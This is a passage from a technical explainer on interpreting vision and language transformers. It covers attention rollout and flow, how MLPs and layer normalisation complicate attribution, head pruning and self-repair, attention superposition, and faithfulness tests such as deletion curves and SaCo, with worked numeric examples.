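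Averaging the first layer's maps gives A and B a weight of 0.5 each at M. Multiplying by the next layer's weight of 1 keeps both at 0.5, so A and B appear equally important. But all of the 4 came from A, and changing B's number from 6 to 600 would not affect the CLS position. Rollout also adds a term for the bypass, but this changes the credit of A and B by the same amount, so they remain equal.

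Keeping accounts gives the right answer. A's account at M is (4, 0) and B's is (0, 6), and the next head turns these into 4 and 0. Elhage and colleagues describe two heads in succession as a "virtual" head. Its attention map is the product of the two heads' maps, and its effect on content is the product of their value and output matrices. In the example, the virtual head that starts with head 2 has a nonzero attention map, but its matrix product is zero. They note that real heads can easily avoid interacting in this way because each one reads and writes only a small part of the residual stream.

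With several heads, this error can occur even when the two tokens carry the same kind of information. If one head had copied both tokens, the same matrix would have moved both numbers into the same entry, and the next layer could not have read one without the other. Multiplying the attention maps of a one-head model can still be misleading, because two tokens may carry different kinds of information and the next layer may read only one kind.

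### MLPs and layer normalisation

Treating an MLP as a fixed linear map hides the fact that its output can depend on tokens in combination, a difficulty that more careful tracking can't remove. Suppose a single attention head gives tokens A and B a weight of 0.5 each, and each has a value of 4. Each token then contributes 2, for a sum of 4. A neuron in the MLP outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 3, or zero if the input is lower, so here it outputs 1. With only A's 2 or only B's 2 as input, it would have output 0. (Vision transformers use a smoother curve, but the same difficulty arises.)

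There is more than one reasonable way to divide this output:

| Rule | Credit to A | Credit to B | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one token's 2 and see how far the output falls | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Multiply each input by the ratio of output to input (1/4) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Multiply each input by the neuron's slope at this point (1) | 2 | 2 | −3 |

The last two rules each replace the neuron with a linear function that gives the right output for this input, but they assign A different amounts of credit. The neuron responds to the two tokens together, and its computation doesn't determine how much of the response belongs to each.

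The example uses only one head. If A had come through one head and B through another, the neuron would still have received 4 and produced 1, and it would be just as unclear how to divide that output between the heads. This is why Abnar and Zuidema caution that analysing single heads requires accounting for how the MLP mixes their outputs. Elhage and colleagues could expand their small models exactly into routes because those models had no MLPs, which make up about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

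Layer normalisation causes a milder version of the problem. Dong and colleagues write it as a rescaling and shift that depend on the input, so it becomes linear if the divisor is held fixed. But every token that contributes to the vector at a position affects that divisor. Suppose token A contributes (2, −2) and token B contributes (6, −6). The sum is (8, −8), with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 8, so normalisation turns it into (1, −1). With the divisor fixed at 8, A's share is (0.25, −0.25) and B's is (0.75, −0.75), which sum to the output. Without B, the divisor would be 2 and the output would still be (1, −1), so three quarters of the output is attributed to a token whose removal would not change it.

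For one image, the MLPs of ViT-Base compute about 7.3 million neuron outputs, and each may depend on a mixture of tokens. A version with one head per layer would compute the same number.

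## Can each head be read as a unit with its own job?

Tracking each token's contribution separately doesn't show which heads carried the information, which people may also need to know to understand or repair a model. If each of ViT-Base's 144 heads had one recognisable job, a person could read a list of jobs instead of 5.6 million attention weights. Early studies of translation models made this seem realistic.

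### Specialised heads and dispensable ones

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) studied transformers that translate English into Russian, German or French. They concentrated on the encoder, which has 6 layers of 8 heads. They estimated how much each head contributed to the model's top choice of word using relevance propagation, which passes an output score backwards through the network. In each layer, a few heads contributed much more than the rest.

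Many of these heads had jobs that were easy to describe. Some gave their largest attention weight to an adjacent token at least 90 percent of the time. Others linked words in a grammatical relation, such as a verb and its object. Related words often stand a fixed distance apart, so Voita and colleagues compared each head with a rule that always guessed the most common distance. In one English-Russian model, the best head for finding a verb's object was right 78 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for the rule. One head in the first layer attended to rare words. In the models trained on film subtitles, it picked out the rarest word in 66 percent of sentences that contained an uncommon one.

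Voita and colleagues then multiplied each encoder head's output by a learned number, called a gate, and continued training with a penalty for every nonzero gate. With 10 of the 48 encoder heads left, English-Russian translation lost 0.15 BLEU. On film subtitles, 4 heads were enough to stay within 0.25 BLEU of the full model. The specialised heads tended to be removed last, and a model with 17 heads still had heads for all the jobs identified earlier.

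Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads from trained models without retraining them. Their English-French model had 96 encoder heads. When they removed one head at a time, translation quality changed by a statistically significant amount for only 8 of the heads, and for half of those it improved.

Michel and colleagues also cut single layers down to their one best head. This caused no significant loss in any layer of BERT, and most layers of the translation model also worked without much loss. But in the last layer that connects the translation model's decoder (the half that writes the translation) to its encoder, it lowered the BLEU score by 13.56 points, from about 36. When they removed heads from all layers together, starting with the least important, they could remove 20 percent of the translation model's heads and 40 percent of BERT's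 before performance suffered noticeably, but beyond that it dropped sharply.

These models had more heads than they needed, and some heads had clear jobs, but those jobs could change. As Voita and colleagues removed more heads, some that had attended to adjacent tokens also began to track grammatical relations. Their models kept training during the removal, so the remaining heads could learn to take over lost functions. Michel and colleagues ruled out such learning by not retraining their models, but a trained model can compensate for a missing head even when its parameters stay the same.

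### Why removing a head can understate its role

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) illustrates self-repair with a hypothetical head that adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next word. Removing the head should lower the score by 0.5, but the score falls by only 0.2 because later parts of the model respond differently. The difference of 0.3 is the amount of self-repair.

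The best-known case comes from GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads. The prompt is "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", and the correct next word is "Mary". Three heads, called name movers, copy "Mary" to the output. The correct name normally scores 2.57 higher than the wrong one. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three name movers changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

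Testing heads one at a time therefore underrates both groups, because the backups make up for the loss of a name mover and do little while the name movers are working. Gong and colleagues measured the effect of removing each head both with the name movers present and with them absent, then ranked the heads by how much the effect grew when the name movers were absent. Their ranking placed a known backup above a randomly chosen other head about 94 percent of the time, compared with about 67 percent for the best method that examined only the intact model. However, the procedure only works if one already knows which heads to remove first. When Gong and colleagues started from other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to 40 percent, which is worse than chance.

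Larger models compensate as well. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed whole attention layers from a language model with 7 billion parameters and found that a later attention layer often contributed more as a result. Dropout can't explain this, because the model was trained without it. Dropout randomly disables parts of a network during training, which could plausibly teach the network to cope with damage.

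Rushing and Nanda removed single heads while running several language models on ordinary text. They found self-repair for many heads in later layers, but it was usually partial and varied greatly from one word to the next. Sometimes the correct word's score even rose when they removed a head that had been raising it.

Despite the name "self-repair", a score can hold up after a head is removed without another part of the model taking over its job. Removing a head's output usually shortens the vector in the residual stream. The final layer normalisation then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this alone makes up for about 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average, though they caution that the figure is rough.

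Another cause is that some later components partly cancel the effect of earlier ones. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. In the example with Mary and John, *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39 percent of the self-repair to two heads that normally lower the score of the name the model is about to predict.

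Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this kind of opposition explains self-repair in general. They studied four language models that judged whether statements were true. They weakened the signal that carried the verdict in steps, rather than deleting it, and measured how later components responded. For 68 of the 81 components tested, the response followed roughly a straight line, as one would expect if the component was already reacting to the signal in the intact model. A backup that switches on when the signal is lost should instead show no response at first and then a sudden one. Of the 68, 52 opposed the signal and 16 reinforced it. In GPT-2 small's name task, seven of the ten heads they could test also followed a straight line, and all seven opposed the signal.

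Ahmad and colleagues chose their 81 components for promoting or suppressing words about truth, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. They also found that normalisation accounted for at most 4.5 percent of the compensation they checked. This is far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate, although the two measurements used different tasks and components. Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single explanation.

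Whatever the mechanism, the effect of removing a head can differ from what the head contributed, just as the effect of covering the patches of sand differed from what the sand added directly. So we can't conclude from the experiment by Michel and colleagues that the other 88 encoder heads did nothing. Rushing and Nanda suggest that self-repair may partly explain why removing them did so little harm. But they don't think it makes such experiments useless, because a few heads matter so much more than the others that they usually stand out even when the model partly compensates.

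### One job spread over several heads

Even a perfect measure of each head's role would be of limited use if heads are the wrong units to study. Several heads might jointly perform one function, and each head might contribute to several functions. Researchers call this attention superposition.

In *Progress on Attention* (2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues looked for it with a multitoken transcoder, a model that learns to imitate one layer of a language model. Its features are directions in the layer's activations that tend to stand for one recognisable thing. The transcoder first computes how active each feature is at every position. It then moves this activity between positions using a mixture of the original heads' attention maps. Each feature has its own learned mixture, which stays the same for all inputs. The transcoder then turns the activity at each destination back into a vector.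 Training penalises both errors in the imitation and the use of many active features.

Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer language model. They also trained versions in which each feature could use the attention map of only one head. If every function belonged to a single head, this restriction should have made little difference, but the restricted versions usually needed 2 to 4 times as many active features to reach the same error. Their features were also harder to understand and more often moved information between tokens with no apparent connection.

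This doesn't prove that the original model spreads its functions across heads. A mixture can give some heads negative weights, which no single attention map allows, and the added flexibility would probably help even if every head had a separate job. Jermyn and colleagues describe the result as only a "moderate update" in favour of superposition. Some of their features also matched known heads quite well. For example, features that continue a repeated sequence, as in the "Zorvik" example, relied mainly on heads already identified as doing this.

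In a further experiment, Jermyn and colleagues looked for functions spread across layers. They trained one dictionary of features on the combined value vectors of the heads in layers 4 and 10, and compared it with separate dictionaries for the two layers. The combined dictionary needed about half as many active features for the same error. They take this as significant evidence that the layers share representations.

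The saving from a combined dictionary is weaker evidence that heads in different layers share a job. Information that stays in the residual stream from layer 4 to layer 10 can appear in the values of both layers, and a combined dictionary can represent it with a single feature. That could account for much of the saving even if the heads used the information for unrelated purposes. Jermyn and colleagues ask readers to treat all of these results as preliminary, like experiments a colleague might describe at a lab meeting.

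Several heads may share even a simple job. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* examines several heads in one layer that attend to the previous token. The strongest gives that token only about 60 percent of its attention, so it probably does something else too. These heads read from parts of the residual stream that overlap about as little as randomly chosen parts would. This weakly suggests that each head copies a different part of the previous position's vector, and that together they copy more of it than a single head could.

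None of this is a clear case of a function spread over several heads. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), who include some of the same researchers, suspected in *HeadVis* that functions are spread this way but had "no confirmed example in a real LLM". They were looking for a behaviour that makes no sense in any single head but becomes clear when several heads are viewed together.

### Several jobs in one head

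Luger and colleagues found good evidence that one head can have several unrelated jobs. They used HeadVis, a tool for studying how a head behaves across a large sample of text, on Claude Haiku 3.5, a language model made by Anthropic. Earlier work had described one of the model's early heads as helping to measure line length by attending from one line break to the previous one.

On ordinary text, the same head also connected the pieces of split years and words. The tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attended from "776" to "1". In "interpretability", it attended from "ability" to "interpret". When Luger and colleagues plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs along the directions in which they varied most, each plot showed separate clusters for the three behaviours. Most of the examples they looked at fitted one of these behaviours.

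Even these simple descriptions were incomplete. When Luger and colleagues tried different years in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Neither its attention maps nor the features involved had revealed this limit.

A head can do several jobs and still keep their results separate for later layers, because it can write in many directions. In ViT-Base, for example, one head's output can vary in up to 64 independent directions. The head could use some for one job and others for another, and a later layer could read only the directions relevant to it. *Beyond Components* also reports independent computations inside single heads of language models, which it finds by splitting the heads into perpendicular directions. So even if we know that a head once measured the length of a line, we can't infer what it contributed to a particular output.

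Another head in Claude Haiku 3.5 turned out to have a broader job than earlier work had suggested. That work had found that the head selects the correct option in multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts in which it was most active were multiple-choice questions. In the examples that Luger and colleagues analysed, the head attended to content that the model had already marked as relevant and copied it. This content could be the answer to a question, the label for a sentiment or the next speaker in a dialogue.

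This head's queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud, unlike those of the head with three jobs. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that it has a single general job, but they are not fully convinced. They examined only a few cases and could not state the job precisely enough to check it against many more.

A head in the middle layers was harder still to understand. Its attention maps were full of places and people, with no obvious pattern. Luger and colleagues suspected that it attends to items that don't belong. They tested this with 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in one country, although one was foreign. In 98 percent of them, the head at the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others.

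The head's behavior was harder to explain on real text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, it attended strongly from "Ivory", the first part of "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". Nothing about the word "a" explains this. Luger and colleagues found that an earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit mentioned earlier in the passage, and had written information related to Zambia at the position of "a". The later head responded to that information, which fits its apparent tendency to attend to things that don't belong together.

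They checked this by changing the country in the passage. The attention weight on "a" was 0.87 with "Ivory Coast", 0.08 with "Zambia", and 0.10 with Zambia's capital, Lusaka. The median for the 51 other African countries they tried was 0.27, well above the result for Zambia but far below 0.87, so a mismatch between countries explains only part of what the head did.

This head's attention map points to "a", but the information that made the head attend there came from "chikumbuso". Finding this requires tracing the earlier head too.

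### When the task fixes only the sum

*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* suggests why a head may have no readable job even when the model's computation is simple and exact. It describes transformers trained on artificial sequences, each generated by several independent hidden processes. To predict well, a model has to keep a separate running estimate for each process. The models stored these estimates in perpendicular parts of the residual stream.

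Some heads specialised in one process, but in other cases several heads handled one process together, or one head contributed to several. Correct predictions depend only on the sum of the heads' outputs, and that sum can be divided among the heads in many ways.

For example, suppose a position needs to copy the colour of token A and the shape of token B, and two heads each attend partly to both tokens. The table also shows how strongly each head's value and output matrices copy each kind of information. A negative number means the head subtracts that information.

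| Head | Attention to A | Attention to B | Strength for colour | Strength for shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.5 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.5 | 2 |

Each head attends to both tokens and handles both kinds of information, but together they produce exactly what is needed, which is A's colour and B's shape. For colour, A's share is 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 1, and B's is 0.2 × 1.5 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0. For shape, A's share is −0.8 + 0.8 = 0, and B's is −0.2 + 1.2 = 1. Someone who examined only head 1 might conclude that it mainly reads A and damages the shape information, and would miss that head 2 cancels the damage.

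As a remedy, the paper proposes effective subspace attention, a single number that combines the attention weights with what the heads' value and output matrices carry into one part of the residual stream. The sums in the example follow the same principle. They would stay the same if the two heads divided the computation differently, so they describe it better than either head's attention map. They also resemble the per-token totals $C(i,j)$ for a single layer, except that each sum covers only one kind of information.

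This freedom therefore makes it hard to name the heads responsible for an output, but not to trace the output to tokens. Effective subspace attention would be harder to use on an ordinary model, because nobody has a list of the quantities the model tracks in a photograph or a page of text. In the artificial sequences, the hidden processes are known in advance.

If the task fixes only the sum of the heads' outputs, models trained separately on the same data might divide that sum differently among their heads. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* compares the heads of language models trained from different random starting points. Heads in the middle layers varied most between training runs, while the residual stream was comparatively stable. In deeper layers, the heads that varied more also tended to be more important than others in the same layer. A list of head jobs made for one model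 may therefore be least reliable for some of the most important heads.

The arithmetic in the example applies equally to image patches, but all of these studies used text or artificial sequences, so they don't show how often vision transformers divide their work in this way. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured attention distances in a vision transformer, which show where its heads look but don't identify their jobs. The head in Claude Haiku 3.5, for instance, attended to the previous token in both split years and split words, but did a different job in each case.

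The number of heads could affect how a model divides its work, and *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* lists it among the factors that matter. Vaswani and colleagues compared models with different head counts, and Voita and colleagues found that models trained from scratch with few heads translated slightly worse than models pruned to the same number. Both comparisons measured only translation quality, so they don't show whether more heads make it harder to trace the output to the right input tokens.

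A direct test would be to train vision transformers of the same width with, say, one, three and twelve heads per layer, apply the same attribution method to each, and check how well its scores predict the effect of covering patches. Heads in a layer with fewer heads have longer value vectors, so a difference between the models could come from either the number of heads or the length of the vectors. The design used by Bhardwaj and colleagues might help separate the two, since their model kept eight heads while giving each one full-width values.

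## How can one tell whether an attribution is right?

Attribution methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. There is no known correct attribution to compare them with. Checking whether the top-scoring patches lie on the dog doesn't show whether an attribution is right, because the model may rely on the background. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, give the example of a classifier that recognises a car partly by the road. Highlighting the road would then be correct, but a comparison with a box drawn around the car would count it as a mistake.

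Researchers test for faithfulness, the degree to which an attribution matches what the model actually used. Most tests change the input or the model and check whether the result is consistent with the attribution scores.

### Removing patches in order

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two tests that many later papers use. The deletion test removes parts of the image, starting with the highest-scoring, and plots the model's probability for the predicted class after each step. If the scores are faithful, the probability should fall quickly and leave a small area under the curve. The insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the parts in the same order, so a larger area is better.

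Suppose the beagle photograph has only five patches, and an attribution ranks them ear, muzzle, fur, sand, sky. The table gives the probability of "beagle" as patches are removed.

| Patches removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score first | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Lowest score first | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0 |

The area under each curve is the average of the midpoints of its five steps. For the first row, the deletion score is (0.70 + 0.35 + 0.15 + 0.075 + 0.025) / 5 = 0.26. The second row, read from right to left, is the insertion curve. The ear alone gives 0.40, adding the muzzle gives 0.70, and so on, for an area of 0.66. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) removes all 196 patches of an image one by one in both orders and uses the difference between the two areas to measure faithfulness. In this example the difference would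 be 0.40, while random scores would average about zero.

Deletion and insertion can rank attributions differently. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharp, concentrated maps score better on deletion, while spread-out maps score better on insertion. It prefers deletion because at least the first steps test the model on images close to the original.

Two other common measures keep the important parts of the image and hide the rest. In *Learn to Rank* (2026), average drop is the percentage by which the model's confidence falls, averaged over images, and average increase is the percentage of images where it rises. In the example, hiding the sand and the sky lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.85, a drop of 5.6 percent. But an attribution that gave every patch the top score would hide nothing and get a perfect drop of zero, so average drop fairly compares only attributions that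 hide similar amounts.

### What to put in place of a patch

A removed pixel must still be given some value. Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant colour for deletion, because a good classifier can often infer the content of a small blurred region from its surroundings. For insertion they started from a blurred image, because restoring regions on a plain background can create false evidence. An oval region, for example, might look like a balloon.

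The choice of fill can change a score more than the choice of method does. On a dataset of cars, Jeanneret and colleagues measured a deletion area of 0.09 for their model's own maps with black fill and 0.20 with blur. Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients of a class score, did worse on the same model with either fill, getting 0.13 with black and 0.26 with blur. But its score with black fill looks better than the model's own score with blur.

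Black squares are also unlike anything in ordinary training images, so confidence may fall because the squares themselves disrupt the model, even if it didn't rely on what they covered. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) points out that with a vision transformer, one can avoid this problem by leaving out the tokens of the removed patches. This isn't possible with a convolutional network, which slides its filters across the whole image. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows examples in which a vision transformer still classifies an image correctly without some of its tokens, while a convolutional network given the masked image assigns it a plausible but wrong class.

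In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) measured how much the method of removing patches matters for a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. They compared attention masking, which blocks attention to the removed patches, with three methods that fill those patches with substitute values.

| Replacement | Deletion area, random scores | Deletion area, best method |
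|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.346 |
| Darkest value in the image | 0.476 | 0.323 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 |

With black fill, confidence fell about as fast whichever patches were removed first, so the test could hardly distinguish any method from random scores. With attention masking, the difference was large. Poolpol and colleagues also conclude that the ranking of methods depends on the fill. The evidence is weaker at the top of the ranking, where the confidence intervals of the two best methods overlapped every time. The study covers one model, which was right for only 57 percent of its test cases.

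Their results also show that some comparisons between methods are unfair. Grad-CAM produces different scores for each class, whereas attention weights are the same for every class. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes and ignored the signs of the gradients, its deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, which is worse than the 0.407 they got from the last layer's attention weights. So part of Grad-CAM's advantage came from using class-specific information.

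Leaving out tokens doesn't solve the problem completely, because a model trained on whole images has rarely or never been trained on images with most of their patches missing. *Learn to Rank* averages its results over black, mean-colour and blurred fills. This makes the results depend less on any one fill, but a bias shared by all three could remain. Another approach, which Poolpol and colleagues trace to Hooker and colleagues, removes the top-scoring parts from the images and retrains the model on what remains. The retrained model has been trained on masked images, but the test then measures a different model from the one that produced the scores. Sarpong and Commey treat whatever replaces a missing feature as part of what an attribution means, and they include reporting such choices in their ten-item checklist for authors.

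Deletion and insertion areas are also hard to compare across models, because some models are more confident than others. Suppose a second model gives half of every probability in the five-patch table. The patches matter in the same proportions, but the deletion area is 0.13 instead of 0.26, which looks better, and the insertion area is 0.33 instead of 0.66, which looks worse. Jeanneret and colleagues correct for this by rescaling each model's average curve by its highest and lowest values before computing the area. Both models in the example then have a deletion area of 0.29.

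### Randomising the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) keeps the image the same, replaces the model's trained parameters with random ones, and computes the attribution again. In the simple model $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient gives the two inputs scores of $w_1$ and $w_2$, so new parameters produce new scores. If a method's scores barely change, we can't infer much from them about what the model learned. The paper randomises the whole model at once, then layer by layer until no trained parameters remain, and finally single layers with the rest intact.

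Some methods that did well on other measures failed because their maps did not depend on the model's parameters. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, names guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method, as an example.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) counters that the outcome depends on the images used. It constructs images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trains one model to recognise the digit and another to recognise the shape. On these images, guided backpropagation passed, because it highlighted the object that determined the label and its maps looked different from those of a random model. Passing is weak evidence in any case, since a method that turned the parameters into meaningless noise would also give different scores after randomisation.

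### Comparing with random scores

Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, ran the usual removal tests on random scores. On three image datasets, random scores often did about as well as published methods and sometimes better. One reason is that the tests remove pixels cumulatively. In one ImageNet example, removing 30 percent of the pixels lowered confidence by more than 0.9 for random scores and two real methods alike, so further removals could no longer distinguish the three.

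Wu and colleagues proposed a coefficient called SaCo. They sort the pixels by score into ten equal groups, replace each group separately with the image's mean colour, and record how far the model's confidence falls. They then compare every pair of groups. If the group with the higher total score causes at least as large a fall as the other, the difference between the two totals counts in favour of the attribution; otherwise it counts against. The coefficient is the sum of the differences in favour minus the sum of those against, divided by the sum of all the differences, so it lies between −1 and 1.

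For example, suppose three groups have total scores of 6, 3 and 1, and removing them lowers the confidence by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2. The first group is correctly ranked above the other two, which adds the score differences of 3 and 5. The second is wrongly ranked above the third, which subtracts their difference of 2. The coefficient is (3 + 5 − 2) / 10 = 0.6. Random scores rank about half the pairs wrongly, so their coefficient averages zero.

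Wu and colleagues tested ten methods on three vision transformers. They set no passing score, but on ImageNet eight methods averaged clearly above zero, while two forms of relevance propagation averaged only 0.01 and 0.02. The last layer's attention weights scored 0.18. Combining attention across layers raised this to 0.25, adding gradients in the last layer alone raised it to 0.38, and doing both gave the highest score, 0.46.

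SaCo has weaknesses too. It still fills the removed pixels with a constant colour, and its scores depend on the number of pixel groups. The best method scored 0.60 with five groups but 0.37 with twenty. SaCo also misses redundancy because it removes one group at a time. If the model can recognise the dog from either ear alone, removing one ear changes the output little, and an attribution that correctly credits both ears loses points.

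In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found that the amount of information a test removes can also distort its result for language models. They examined two existing measures that mask tokens at random, with probabilities set by the attribution. The sufficiency measure keeps each token with a probability equal to its score, between 0 and 1, and checks how close the model's output stays to the original. The comprehensiveness measure removes each token with that probability and checks how far the output moves. The number of tokens kept or removed therefore depends on how large the scores are overall.

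In the sufficiency test on film reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average, while five of the six published methods tested kept 17 to 21 and the sixth kept 8. Random scoring got 0.132 for sufficiency, which was higher than all six. Only Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, did better, with 0.138, and it kept 62 words.

Huang and Chan fix this by raising all of an attribution's scores to the same power, chosen so that their average equals a set fraction. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04 keep 1.1 tokens on average. Their square roots, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, keep 1.6 and leave the order unchanged. Huang and Chan repeat the test for fractions from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the resulting curve.

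Huang and Chan applied this to two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on five datasets. Random scores now had the lowest average sufficiency in both models, at 0.427 and 0.365, while the best methods reached 0.505 and 0.467. But on comprehensiveness, random scores still beat three methods in one model and two in the other. In the model where they beat three, much of this came from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions whose unusually large values dominate the average. Even the better methods beat random scores only when the set fraction was above about one half. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models need that much context or whether the methods put the top tokens in the wrong order.

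### Agreement and validity

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines faithfulness by two conditions. Agreement requires the attribution scores to predict the effects of a stated set of interventions, such as masking a token, to within a chosen tolerance. Validity requires the model's training to have covered interventions of that kind. Covering parts of an image with black patches fails validity for an ordinary image classifier, because its training didn't include images altered that way. Gradients can fail agreement, because they measure the response to a tiny change, whereas removing a token is a large change.

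Madsen and colleagues meet the validity condition by training a language model, Steerling-8B, to fill in masked tokens, so masked tokens are a normal input for it. An image classifier trained only on whole images would need further training on masked ones, which would change the model being explained.

Whether an attribution meets the agreement condition depends on which interventions are in the set. In the earlier example of a neuron that responds only when its input exceeds 3, removing either of two tokens lowers the output by 1. A score of 1 for each token is therefore exactly right for single removals. But these scores imply a fall of 2 when both tokens are removed, and the output can fall by only 1.

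### Masking a token also moves attention

These tests all score tokens and don't identify which heads carried a token's information. Two models could produce the same deletion curve while using different heads. Testing a claim about heads requires changing the heads themselves, as Gema and colleagues did by disabling the heads they had ranked highest. Even then, self-repair can hide part of the effect.

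Heads also affect what a masking test measures. In the earlier example with two heads and two patches, patch A contributed +0.03 to the "beagle" score, but masking it raised the score by 1.47 because attention moved to patch B. The attribution of +0.03 is exactly right if the attention weights are held fixed, but has the wrong sign if they can change.

In their main tests, Huang and Chan let the model recompute its attention after each masking. They also ran a version they call fixed routing, in which the model reuses the attention maps from the intact text, so the output changes mainly because the masked tokens no longer supply their content. Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness in both models when attention was recomputed. With fixed routing, it stayed first in one model but came seventh out of nine in the other, though BoolQ accounts for part of that drop.

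Fixed routing has its own validity problem, because a model in training never combines the attention weights from one input with the values from another. But it tests a method that freezes attention more directly than ordinary masking does. If such a method predicts the changes under fixed routing but not under ordinary masking, the tokens probably also affected where the heads attended.

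## Can the heads' attention maps be combined into one reliable map?

A model computes its attention weights anyway, so collecting them takes almost no extra compute. Many methods for explaining vision transformers therefore try to turn the 144 attention maps of a model like ViT-Base into one score per patch. They have to combine the heads within each layer and then combine the layers.

### Rollout and flow

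Attention rollout, the method of Abnar and Zuidema, first averages the heads' maps in each layer into one table $W$. It then assumes that the attention block adds to each position a weighted average of the vectors at all positions, which leaves out the value and output matrices. Under this assumption a layer turns the vectors $X$ into $X + WX = (W + I)X$, where the identity matrix $I$ represents the bypass through the residual stream. Halving the sum makes each row add up to 1 again:

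$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I$$

Rollout multiplies these tables from the first layer to the last, with $\tilde A_l = A_l\,\tilde A_{l-1}$. The CLS row of the final product gives each token's score. The score is a sum over all routes from the token to the CLS position, and each route contributes the product of the weights along it. Rollout always gives attention and the residual connection half the weight each, so an attention block that barely changes a vector gets the same share as one that replaces most of it.

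Attention flow treats the same tables as a network of pipes. Each weight is a pipe's capacity, and a token's score is the largest amount that can flow between it and the CLS position. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, and routes that share a pipe must divide its capacity.

Suppose there is no bypass and the CLS position gives a weight of 0.5 to each of positions P and Q. P gives 0.9 to token A and 0.1 to token B, while Q gives 0.4 to A and 0.6 to B. Rollout gives A a score of 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.65 and B a score of 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.35. With flow, at most 0.5 can flow from A through P and 0.4 through Q, for a score of 0.9. The limits for B are 0.1 and 0.5, for a score of 0.6. The flow scores don't sum to 1 because flow calculates each token's maximum separately. They are also proportionally closer than the rollout scores, which fits Abnar and Zuidema's observation that flow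 tends to spread credit over a set of tokens while rollout is more focused.

Flow takes far more computation than rollout. According to Abnar and Zuidema, the computation for flow is proportional to the square of the depth times the fourth power of the number of tokens, while for rollout it is proportional to the depth times the square of the number of tokens. For ViT-Base, the first product is about 470,000 times the second.

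In their six-layer model of verb agreement, rollout at the last layer had an average rank correlation of 0.71 with the effect of blanking out each word, and flow had 0.70. The first layer's ordinary attention weights reached 0.69, so both methods were hardly better than using that layer alone. When they tested DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on film reviews, the correlations with gradients were only 0.13 for rollout, 0.14 for flow and 0.09 for ordinary attention.

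Abnar and Zuidema simplify by averaging the heads in each layer, but they warn that the MLPs mix the heads' outputs. Rolling out each head separately would ignore this mixing, since head 3 of one layer has no special connection to head 3 of the next. To study a single head, they therefore multiply its map by the rollout of the layers below, with the heads in those layers combined.

### Weighting the maps by gradients

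Rollout, like the attention weights it is built from, is the same for every class. In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2021), Chefer, Gur and Wolf also objected that rollout doesn't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it, so contributions that should cancel add up instead.

Their method multiplies every entry of every head's map by a gradient before averaging. The gradient $\nabla A_h(i,j)$ measures how fast the class score would change if the attention weight $a_h(i,j)$ rose slightly. The method does not use the attention weight itself but a relevance value $R_h(i,j)$, which it gets by relevance propagation:

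$$\bar A = \operatorname{mean}_h\big[(\nabla A_h \odot R_h)^+\big]$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, and the plus sign means clipping, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Later that year, Chefer, Gur and Wolf, in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, replaced the relevance values with the attention weights, which are much easier to obtain:

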